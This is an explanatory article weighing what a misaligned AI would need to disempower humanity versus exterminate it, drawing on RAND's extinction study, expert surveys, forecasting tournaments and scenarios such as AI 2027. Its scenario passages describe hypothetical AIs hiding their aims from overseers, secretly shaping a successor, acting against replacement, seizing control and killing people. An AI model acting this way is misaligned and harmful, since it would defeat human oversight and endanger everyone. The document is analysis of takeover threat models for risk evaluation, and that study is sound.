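# What an AI would need to disempower humanity, compared with what it would need to exterminate it

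## The two outcomes and how to compare what they require

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence seizes effectively all decisive power from humans. Most writing on the subject concerns misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. People could obstruct such a system by shutting it down, building a competitor or using up resources that would serve its aims. To prevent this, it might take away humanity's capacity to resist while leaving most people alive, or it might try to kill everyone. These outcomes may require quite different things of the AI, although both would be permanent and discussions of AI risk often treat them as a single disaster. An evaluator who sets a danger threshold for new models needs to know which outcome requires less, because a model would meet that requirement first.

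One intuition is that disempowering humanity is easier than exterminating it, because the AI can leave most people alone. Someone seizing a country has to deal with the army and the treasury but can ignore the shepherds in the hills, while someone who wants everyone dead has to find the shepherds too. The opposite intuition is that disempowerment is harder, because the AI has to control living people forever, and any generation of the shepherds' descendants might revolt. Both views are partly right, and they don't quite contradict each other, because the first is about how many people the AI has to act on and the second is about how long it has to keep acting.

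### What counts as each outcome

Extermination means deliberately killing everyone, or so many people that the survivors cannot recover. Extinction is the death of every human from any cause, so an AI could bring about extinction without attempting extermination, for instance by destroying the conditions people need to survive while pursuing another goal. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to resist or reverse control by AI, whether or not people die.

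Under that last clause, an AI able to exterminate humanity is also able to disempower it, because dead people cannot resist. As the philosopher Adam Bales writes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), "nonexistence typically precludes influence". Disempowerment in the broad sense therefore cannot require more than extermination does. But this follows from the definitions alone, so it doesn't help an evaluator. The useful comparison is between extermination and disempowerment with survivors, in which a large part of humanity stays alive. Neither of these outcomes includes the other, and either could require less.

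Predicting extinction and predicting permanent disempowerment require different arguments. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, which they say could coexist with "continued biological survival and material prosperity". They argue that extinction needs separate analysis because people live all over the world in different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Someone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, which is also why researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, could study extinction as a problem in itself. A prediction of permanent disempowerment needs an explanation of why people could never regain control. Showing that people have handed decisions to machines is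 not enough if they still have the right to overrule the machines, something to replace them with, and institutions that could change the arrangement.

### Three ways to lose power

Bales starts from two philosophical ideas of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. He derives three kinds of human disempowerment from these ideas.

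Domination is illegitimate power over someone. An employer who keeps a migrant worker's passport can make that worker take any shift, and dominates the worker even in a week when the employer gives no orders. Bales contrasts this with an honourable basketball coach. The coach also tells people what to do, but with the team's consent and for its good, so nobody would say that the coach disempowers the players.

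Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. For example, a village could lose that power if an upstream factory drained its stream, even if the factory's owners gave the villagers no orders and didn't know they existed.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People can lose that influence and still live comfortably, just as tenants in a company town may have good houses and steady wages but no vote on what the company builds.

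The kinds can occur separately, and not all of them match disempowerment as defined above. Bales imagines humans keeping the Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy, perhaps because humans hold weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. He counts this, with some hesitation, as disenfranchisement. But people with a working deterrent can still resist, so they are not disempowered in the sense used here.

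Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful. His argument begins by blocking a shortcut. An AI that gains power does not automatically take it from anyone: a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and influential, and the patients gain too. Several further claims help to get from powerful AI to radical human loss:

- Some AI systems have goals that stretch over long periods and large scales, since a system with a modest goal has little reason to seize everything.
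- They are far more capable than people at many relevant tasks, and more numerous, and people hand them a good deal of power voluntarily.
- Force serves them better than trade. War is costly even for the winner, and humans would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled.
- There is a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which AI can control people and still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance.

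An AI below that zone cannot control humanity, and one above it would gain little from doing so. An AI above the zone might still incapacitate people by taking the resources they live on, as the factory does to the village. Bales says radical disempowerment doesn't require all of these claims to hold, and he considers the existing arguments for them speculative.

Bales's argument gives only limited support to the view that disempowerment is the harder outcome. He sets extinction aside, so he shows that radical disempowerment requires a lot, but not that extermination would require less. Several of his conditions also concern motive. Whether a goal is broad, or whether force works better than trade, affects whether an AI would try. A comparison of requirements has to assume that the AI is trying in both cases and ask what it would need to succeed. The power Bales has in mind also includes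 money, technology and control of institutions, some of which people may give away, so an AI could become very powerful in that sense without being extraordinarily clever.

### Five measures of what an outcome requires

Scores on five measures describe an AI's capability more accurately than a single number, like a chess rating, with a threshold for each outcome.

*Reach* is the share of people, places or institutions that an action affects. *Physical means* are the machines, materials, energy and labour the AI can use. *Speed* matters relative to the response window, the time between when humans could first notice an attempt and when they lose the power to stop it. *Tolerance for failure* is how far an attempt can fall short and still give the AI what it needs. *Duration* is how long the effort must last, including any enforcement, the ongoing work of keeping a living population from regaining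 power.

The table gives first expectations for each measure, some of which may not survive a closer look.

| Measure | Extermination | Disempowerment with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Nearly everyone, however remote | Every body able to mount serious resistance; most people can go untouched |
| Physical means | Enough to kill across the planet, then to run without human workers | Enough to disable or hold chosen institutions; people can go on working |
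| Speed | Faster than people can protect themselves | Faster than an organised response, or slow enough to escape notice |
| Tolerance for failure | Fails if a group survives that can recover | Fails if one strong opponent stays in the field |
| Duration | Ends with the killing | Lasts as long as there are people |

Disempowerment requires *less* capability than extermination only if it requires no more on any of the five measures and less on at least one. If it requires less on some measures and more on others, it requires *different* capability, and which outcome is easier depends on what a particular AI is good at.

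This example uses invented scores from 0 to 10 for each demand, in the order of the table, with a low tolerance for failure counting as a high demand. Suppose extermination scores (9, 7, 5, 8, 2) and disempowerment with survivors scores (4, 4, 5, 6, 9). An AI with abilities of (5, 5, 6, 7, 9) could then disempower humanity but not exterminate it. An AI with (9, 8, 6, 8, 3) could exterminate humanity but not keep it disempowered, so neither outcome is easier overall. Now suppose lasting control turns out to be easy, and the final 9 drops to 2. Disempowerment then demands no more than extermination on any measure and less on some, so the stronger claim, that it requires less, is true. In this example, the two intuitions disagree only about the score for lasting control.

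The real requirements are harder to list, partly because each outcome can be reached by more than one route, and the comparison depends on the least demanding route open to the AI in question. An AI that already runs power grids and payment systems at its owners' request has physical means without having to seize them. In gradual disempowerment, where people lose influence as AI replaces them step by step, AI may never seize anything.

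### Why published odds do not settle the question

Published expert estimates mostly give one number covering both outcomes. The best-known come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

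A researcher who answered 5% might have put 4.9 points on extinction and 0.1 on disempowerment with survivors, or the reverse. When Grace and colleagues reworded the question to name human inability to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10%, even though the new question described a narrower event. Another question in the survey covered outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", where extinction is only an example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

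People who cite the survey often leave out the disempowerment half of its merged question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the survey's mean for the next hundred years, 14.4%, as "extinction risk", even though it warns that definitions of doom vary. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's framing as alarmist, but merging the two outcomes is a fault whether or not the framing is alarmist.

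No newer results have replaced these. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* still used the 2023 figures as its benchmark. Its own survey of the audience at a Harvard event adapted the merged question, so it has the same problem. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

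Individual estimates are even less precise. They are usually called p(doom), a person's guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put a 10–25% chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could describe disempowerment, extermination or neither.

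Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on which outcome is named, as those of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton show. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" within 20 years, and elsewhere more than 50% for "the existential threat", though the time limit may account for part of the gap. Yet *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists 50% as Hinton's estimate of human extinction. Newspapers also blur the distinction between extinction and other existential threats. In September 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported it under a headline about extinction.

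In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about the two outcomes separately in a survey for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would advance beyond human control. These figures don't settle what each outcome would require, because the likelihood of an outcome depends not only on what an AI could do but also on what it would try to do and what people would let it do. Someone may think loss of control is more likely only because it could happen without any AI attempting it.

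### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

Today's AI systems probably can't bring about either outcome. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they can't cause humanity to lose control, and that an AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. An AI would probably need these abilities to escape human control and stay free of it, whichever outcome it pursued.

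METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has looked more closely at particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic was less sure of its precautions, and rated it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent catastrophe if a model did have a pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered.

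In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their effort as relatively lightweight, and gave the company a right of veto, though Anthropic removed nothing.

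Limited capability keeps people safe only while the limits last. For its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much wider access to Anthropic's data. It again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Models that speed up AI research would shorten the time until capability is no longer the constraint. That point may also be hard to predict. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

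## Estimate what killing everyone would take

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND examined whether AI could kill all of humanity, rather than most of it. They did not consider whether an AI would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three dangers often called existential.

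The test is lopsided. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but a failure to find one among three dangers would not prove it.

### RAND's verdicts on three dangers

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. The worst fires would still put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would survive and could rebuild the species.

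RAND asked a narrow question, whether anyone would survive. News coverage in October 2026 seemed to contradict RAND's answer. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reported on a Lancet study of 17 global threats to health, and named nuclear war as another threat that could end humanity this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quoted a warning that either danger, though unlikely, would "inflict an apocalypse on humanity", but an apocalypse can leave millions of survivors.

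The conclusion on pathogens is less certain. Vermeer writes that the team did consider a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report itself is more guarded, judging by the passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The researchers could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. They thought lethality could probably come close to 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

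Deliberate overheating of the planet came closest to disproving the paper's hypothesis. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The paper called this a "true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis. It also said it was unclear what AI would contribute, and AI's role is harder to identify here than in the other dangers.

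Each of these verdicts considers one danger on its own. A capable adversary might combine several, as the authors acknowledge, and then no single method would have to be nearly perfect. That makes the nuclear verdict less reassuring, because nuclear weapons might contribute to extinction even if they couldn't kill everyone by themselves.

### Why the last fraction is the hardest

A short formula shows how close to perfect an attempt would have to be:

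survivors = population × (1 − reach × lethality)

Lethality is the share of the people reached who die. In a population of 8.2 billion, an attack that reaches everyone and kills 99.99% of them leaves 820,000 people alive. An attack that reaches 99.9% of humanity and kills everyone it reaches leaves 8.2 million. When reach and lethality are both below 100%, the shortfalls roughly add up, so 99.9% reach with 99.9% lethality leaves about 16.4 million.

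To get the number of survivors below 5,000, reach times lethality would have to exceed 99.99994%, sparing no more than one person in 1.64 million. An attack that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave 8.2 million people alive, 1,640 times that threshold.

An AI could not count on killing the survivors by repeating the same attack, because they are the people the first round missed. They live far from anyone else, sealed themselves off in time, or happened to be resistant. If each round killed 99.9% of whoever was left, the first would leave 8.2 million people, the second 8,200 and the third about eight, but this assumes that every round reaches the survivors as easily as the first reached everybody. If a million people are out of reach of a method, they will still be alive after ten rounds of it.

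A slow attack loses reach over time, because people who hear of a disaster isolate themselves. Each death also takes more effort as fewer people remain. One disaster in a large city can affect millions of people, while finding the last 100,000 might mean finding a thousand settlements of a hundred people each, all of them already on guard.

The formula counts human resistance only as something that lowers reach. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, includes it as a separate condition. To cause extinction, a catastrophe has to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Humanity's ability to learn of the threat and respond to it must also be too weak to prevent this. An attack could therefore score high on the formula and still fail because people discovered it early and stopped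 it.

### How few people could recover

Extermination succeeds once the survivors are too few to recover, and nobody knows exactly how few that is. Vermeer puts the population that could eventually revive the species at "a few thousand people". In a large forecasting tournament, discussed below, humanity counted as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained, but that was a rule for settling forecasts, not a biological finding.

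Genetics gives some reason to think that a group of survivors would need thousands of people, rather than millions, to recover. In a simple model, an isolated population with N breeding adults loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its genetic variation by chance in each generation. With 50 breeding adults, the loss is 1% per generation, or nearly 10% after ten generations, and inbreeding soon becomes a serious problem. With 2,500, the loss is 0.02% per generation, which hardly matters. A real group would need more people than the number of breeding adults in the model, because some people are too old or too young to have children and some never do.

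Humanity's survival would also depend on how the survivors were distributed, not just how many there were. If five thousand people were split into a hundred groups that never met, instead of living in one valley, they would form a hundred populations of 50, any of which could die out after a bad winter. According to RAND, even a viable remnant would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so a high risk of extinction could remain after the killing had stopped.

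The uncertainty about the threshold makes little difference to the attacker, who would have almost no room for failure either way. If 1,000 people could recover, the attack would have to kill 99.99999% of humanity, and if recovery took 10,000 people, it would have to kill 99.9999%. Even if recovery took a million, far more than biologists estimate, the attack would still have to kill about 99.99%.

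### Are RAND's four capabilities all necessary?

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. If so, evaluators could rule out extermination by any model that reliably lacked one of them, however good it was at the other three. But the list doesn't quite match the report's requirements for particular scenarios, which The Sociable quotes. The requirements for the pathogen scenario omit persuasion and concealment, and those for overheating the planet omit the ability to run without people.

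Extermination by definition requires the objective of killing everyone, but extinction may not. Vermeer says that none of the RAND team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for those scenarios, but smaller disasters could. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's AI could help to start one by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. RAND estimates, however, that such a war would leave survivors.

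*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from the AI risk education project AISafety.info, poses a more serious challenge. It describes an AI that already controls the world and expands its industry without any interest in people either way. The AI might cover the land with power plants and factories until waste heat made the planet uninhabitable, killing even remote villagers who were no threat to it. This is a real gap in RAND's list, but it doesn't make extinction any easier, because an AI that can heat the Earth with its own factories has more physical means than any of the RAND scenarios requires. And since the comparison already assumes that the AI is trying, removing the objective from the list of capabilities doesn't change the result.

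Control of physical systems has the strongest case for being necessary, because killing anyone requires a physical effect. Both scenarios require it in some form, but the AI need not own the machinery. According to RAND, an AI could act through capable robots or through people who help it, so strong persuasion can partly make up for weak robotics.

How much persuasion and concealment an AI would need depends on how long people could interfere and how much control they had handed over. Overheating the planet would be a slow industrial project that anyone measuring the air could detect, so the AI would have to deceive observers for years. A faster attack would require less deception. The AI would also need less persuasion if its operators had already given it the relevant systems for ordinary commercial reasons.

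The AI would also need to operate without humans. Vermeer's argument for this follows directly from the survivor formula. The first attack leaves people alive, and the follow-up has to be carried out as society collapses and power stations shut down. An AI that depends on human technicians would be killing the people who maintain it. The requirement doesn't apply if the process continues by itself after the AI has stopped, as it would with long-lived gases, and the AI doesn't care about its own survival. An AI that wants to exist afterwards must be self-sufficient whatever weapon it uses.

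Only control of physical systems, directly or through people, seems necessary in every case. The other three are necessary for some routes and some motives, and they can partly replace one another. RAND's own scenarios therefore don't fully support clearing a model because it is bad at deception, for example. Even all four together aren't sufficient, since each scenario would still be, in Vermeer's words, "immensely challenging to carry out".

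### What forecasters thought

The best-known collection of arguments that killing everyone is hard comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about geopolitics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and had incentives to persuade one another.

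Rose Hadshar and the institute summarised what they said about AI. The table gives median probabilities by 2100, and its last column shows the second probability divided by the first.

| Cause and forecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
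| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The ratio is a rough guide to how often the forecasters expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. A ratio of two medians isn't a proper conditional probability, and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. The superforecasters gave nuclear war and engineered disease almost no chance of causing extinction, much as RAND did for nuclear weapons. They thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. So even the sceptics seem to have believed that an AI could do something the weapons alone could not.

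The teams' case against extinction was mostly about logistics. Millions of people live in very remote places, and people everywhere would defend themselves. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that depend on nobody else. Another compared such people to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate. That is a good argument for predicting what an AI would do, but it only gives the AI a reason to stop after killing 99% of people. It doesn't show that the AI would be unable to kill the rest.

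The forecasts deserve less weight than the arguments. No one can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers scored the long-range answers partly by how well participants predicted each other's. The participants also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a September 2025 follow-up, which found that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

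Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a commenter noted that rewording a question had changed the general public's estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. It is unknown whether the wording also affected the superforecasters' estimates.

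Doubts about the pace of AI explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with the 0.225% the same people gave for extinction from AI without the assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So the superforecasters thought humanity would very probably survive even if the technology arrived, and their reasons must concern such an AI's goals, how people would respond, or the difficulty of killing everyone.

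A second project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), looked for the source of the disagreement by bringing together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for eight weeks in 2023. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery for at least a million years. At the end, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants.

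The two groups differed on four main points, one of which was whether killing everyone would remain hard for an advanced AI. But that can't explain the whole gap between their forecasts. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which wouldn't require a near-perfect attack, the medians were still 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. As Rosenberg and colleagues observe, the two sides disagree about more than whether a handful of people would survive. The figures do suggest that the sceptics give more weight to logistics. The probability they gave for existential catastrophe was about an eighth of the one they gave for more than 60% deaths, while for the concerned group it was nearly two thirds.

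### Why a list of known weapons can't settle it

The concerned group's main reply was that people's failure to think of a way to kill everyone is "not much grounds for optimism", because an AI far more intelligent than any human should be expected to find methods that humans can't. Similarly, a medieval garrison could have correctly assessed every way it knew of to breach its walls and still not have anticipated aircraft.

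This reasoning is sound within limits. The easiest route sets the requirement, so a study of three routes can show that the requirement is no higher than the easiest of them, but it can't rule out an easier fourth. New inventions can therefore only lower the requirement if defences stay fixed. But defences change, and some tournament forecasters expected AI to improve security as well as undermine it.

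The group also questioned whether people would stay as dispersed as they are now. One participant imagined an AI that first spends years building the economy and winning public favour, until very few people live anywhere inaccessible and the AI has excellent information about where they are. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* similarly replies that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry. In both arguments, the AI has a great deal of power before the killing begins.

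One sceptic replied that an AI might come up with new ideas for causing extinction, but that the ability to carry them out was just as important and perhaps the harder part. An unknown weapon would still have to satisfy the survivor formula. It would have to reach people in the desert and on islands, and kill practically all of them before they could react. Somebody would also have to invent, test and manufacture it, which takes equipment and time as well as intelligence. On this view, a new technology might make the last fraction of the population easier to reach, but the AI would still have to reach them.

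How much the objection matters depends on the AI. It is close to decisive for a system vastly beyond human ability, and nobody should take comfort from RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons in that case. But an evaluator setting a threshold is concerned with the *weakest* AI that could succeed, which is the least likely to have invented an entirely new way of killing. The objection also applies to disempowerment that leaves survivors, since an AI that can invent new weapons can presumably invent new ways to disarm an army or hold a government hostage. Unknown technologies therefore lower the requirements for both outcomes, and are not by themselves a reason to think extermination becomes the easier one.

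## Decide whether killing everyone requires taking control first

RAND's scenarios begin with an AI attacking a humanity that still governs itself. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied that an AI could take control first. People who seize power rarely kill all their new subjects. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of their opponents' ability to fight, that everyone else gives in. The Observatory's example is the Dutch surrender of 1940, which followed a bombing of Rotterdam that killed about 0.01% of the country's people. An AI might need even less force if it could persuade people not to resist, or hire them to do its work. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace. If so, an AI capable of taking control would need little more to exterminate humanity.

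One reader objected that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only whether AI could kill everyone, and a loss of control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. A defender of the argument replied that whoever controls a population can, by definition, do anything to it, including turning one part against another, and has no need to hurry.

The objector is right about RAND's question. RAND researchers, including Alvin Moon, who also worked on the extinction paper, have since studied the loss of human control separately. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) warn that no single change in gradual disempowerment looks catastrophic, and they advise organisations to check whether they could still restore human decision-making. But the Observatory is right that killing a free and alert humanity may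 be much harder than killing a subdued one. In RAND's pandemic scenario, for example, some communities might survive by isolating themselves, which they could do only if nobody stopped them.

The argument "by definition" has a gap, though, because control comes in degrees. People who surrender usually expect to live, so they may obey an order to go back to work but still fight an order to die. The Dutch figure is for surrender to foreign rule, and an AI trying to kill its subjects might need much more control over them.

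### What logic settles

As the definitions imply, disempowerment in the broad sense can't demand more capability than extermination. To put this in symbols, suppose that one number can measure capability. Let S be what the easiest route to disempowerment with survivors demands, and E what the easiest extermination demands. Disempowerment of any kind then demands

D = min(S, E)

If S is 3 and E is 5, D is 3. If S is 8 and E is 5, D is 5, and the easiest way to disempower humanity is to kill everyone. We can't tell from the formula which case is real.

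If an AI had to take control before it could kill everyone, extermination would demand at least as much as taking control. It could still demand less than disempowerment with survivors, because the AI would need control only until everyone was dead, whereas an AI that left survivors would have to keep control of them. The comparison would then depend on whether killing a subdued population demands more than keeping it subdued.

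An AI wouldn't strictly need control over humanity to exterminate it, if its attack was fast enough and reached everyone. It would need to command whatever did the killing, but that is much less than commanding the world's governments and armies. Whether it would take control first in practice depends on whether people could interfere with its preparations and whether it still needed their labour.

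### Control first, killing later

The best-known story of this kind is the "race" ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most advanced AI is misaligned but keeps using it. The AI keeps doing useful work and doesn't try to escape, but it secretly designs a successor to serve its aims, and senior officials come to rely on the successor's advice. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of keeping control. By then the AI could perhaps stage an open coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it works through existing institutions.

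The AI does not kill people until two and a half years later. In the meantime it directs them in building factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 it makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that leaves it without a rival. By 2030 the robot economy can run without human workers, and people are in the way of its expansion. The AI then kills nearly everyone in one attack, and drones hunt down the rest.

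Lifland explained these choices in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). An escaped AI would have little computing power, because the leading companies own most of the advanced chips, and it would be more likely to be noticed the further it spread. An AI that stays can come to direct the company and then the government. It delays the killing because waiting has almost no downside and lets it make certain that its industrial base can run without people. Lifland admitted that he and his co-authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

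In this story, the AI needs more to exterminate humanity than to take control. It has effectively won by the end of 2027, but it doesn't yet have the robots it would need in a world without people. The capabilities in the story would be enough, but they may not be the minimum, because the story's AI is unusually patient and a bolder one might have struck with less.

The AI could also choose not to kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would do so at under 50%, and said that many of the people who wrote the scenario were close to 50% at the time. Moving people out of the way instead would slow the AI's industry only a little. An AI in this position has already disempowered humanity, whatever it does with the survivors.

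It also faces no AI on the human side. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which takes up a critique by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, Kokotajlo responded to the suggestion that people should have their own loyal AIs by writing that, in the race ending, humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. If people did have loyal AIs, both taking control and killing everyone would be harder.

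The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027 and surpassing people at every mental task that December. The authors have revised their dates several times. They moved their forecasts later during 2025, and in January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and gave no date for humanity's destruction.

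The forecasts then moved back towards earlier dates, as FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also found. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, companies would reach the milestone in mid-2027. The forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make the dates later. All these revisions change how soon the abilities are expected to arrive, not the order of events.

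### Killing as a means to control

An AI might instead kill people because it can't get control otherwise. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* tells such a story, which he calls his "worst nightmare" and "not a prediction". As Lifland recalled it in the interview, the AI causes mass deaths and then protects only the countries that agree to help it. It can't yet look after itself, so it needs some people to stay alive and cooperate.

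Even with all those deaths, this isn't extermination, because the AI kills to frighten and weaken people and then bargains with the survivors. If it killed them too, it would lose the workers it was bargaining for, so only an AI that was self-sufficient or indifferent to its own survival could take control by killing everyone.

Lifland thought that escaping and attacking early would usually be harder than staying in the company, with an important exception for an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon and can't make its successor share its aims. Waiting would leave that AI with no chance of success, so it might accept a poor chance now. The order of events can therefore depend on how much time the AI thinks it has, as well as on how capable it is.

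### Both at once

A single attack could both kill people and destroy their ability to resist. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, argues that a violent takeover would look roughly like this. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would mount a desperate defence, and either they would beat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains limit deaths while they work, but deaths can jump when they fail, much as a disease kills far more people once the hospitals are full. Levin therefore expects either few people or nearly everyone to die, and compares this to airliner accidents, which mostly kill nobody or everybody.

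The point about failing defences is good, and it means that an attack on the systems that keep people alive could go a long way towards both disempowering humanity and exterminating it. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because an airliner's passengers are all in one place, while humanity is spread over a planet. Levin also suggests that a superintelligence could have far more killing power than it needed, as people did within decades of inventing nuclear weapons. But nuclear arsenals are a poor example of the power to kill everyone, because adding explosive power doesn't mean reaching more people.

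Levin's argument also assumes that people see the danger while they can still fight. In AI 2027 they don't, because the AI has spent years earning their trust. An AI that has to fight for control is more likely to kill everyone while taking it than an AI that people have willingly put in charge.

### How many people might die in a takeover

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives the most detailed published estimates. If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

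| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 25% | 15% |
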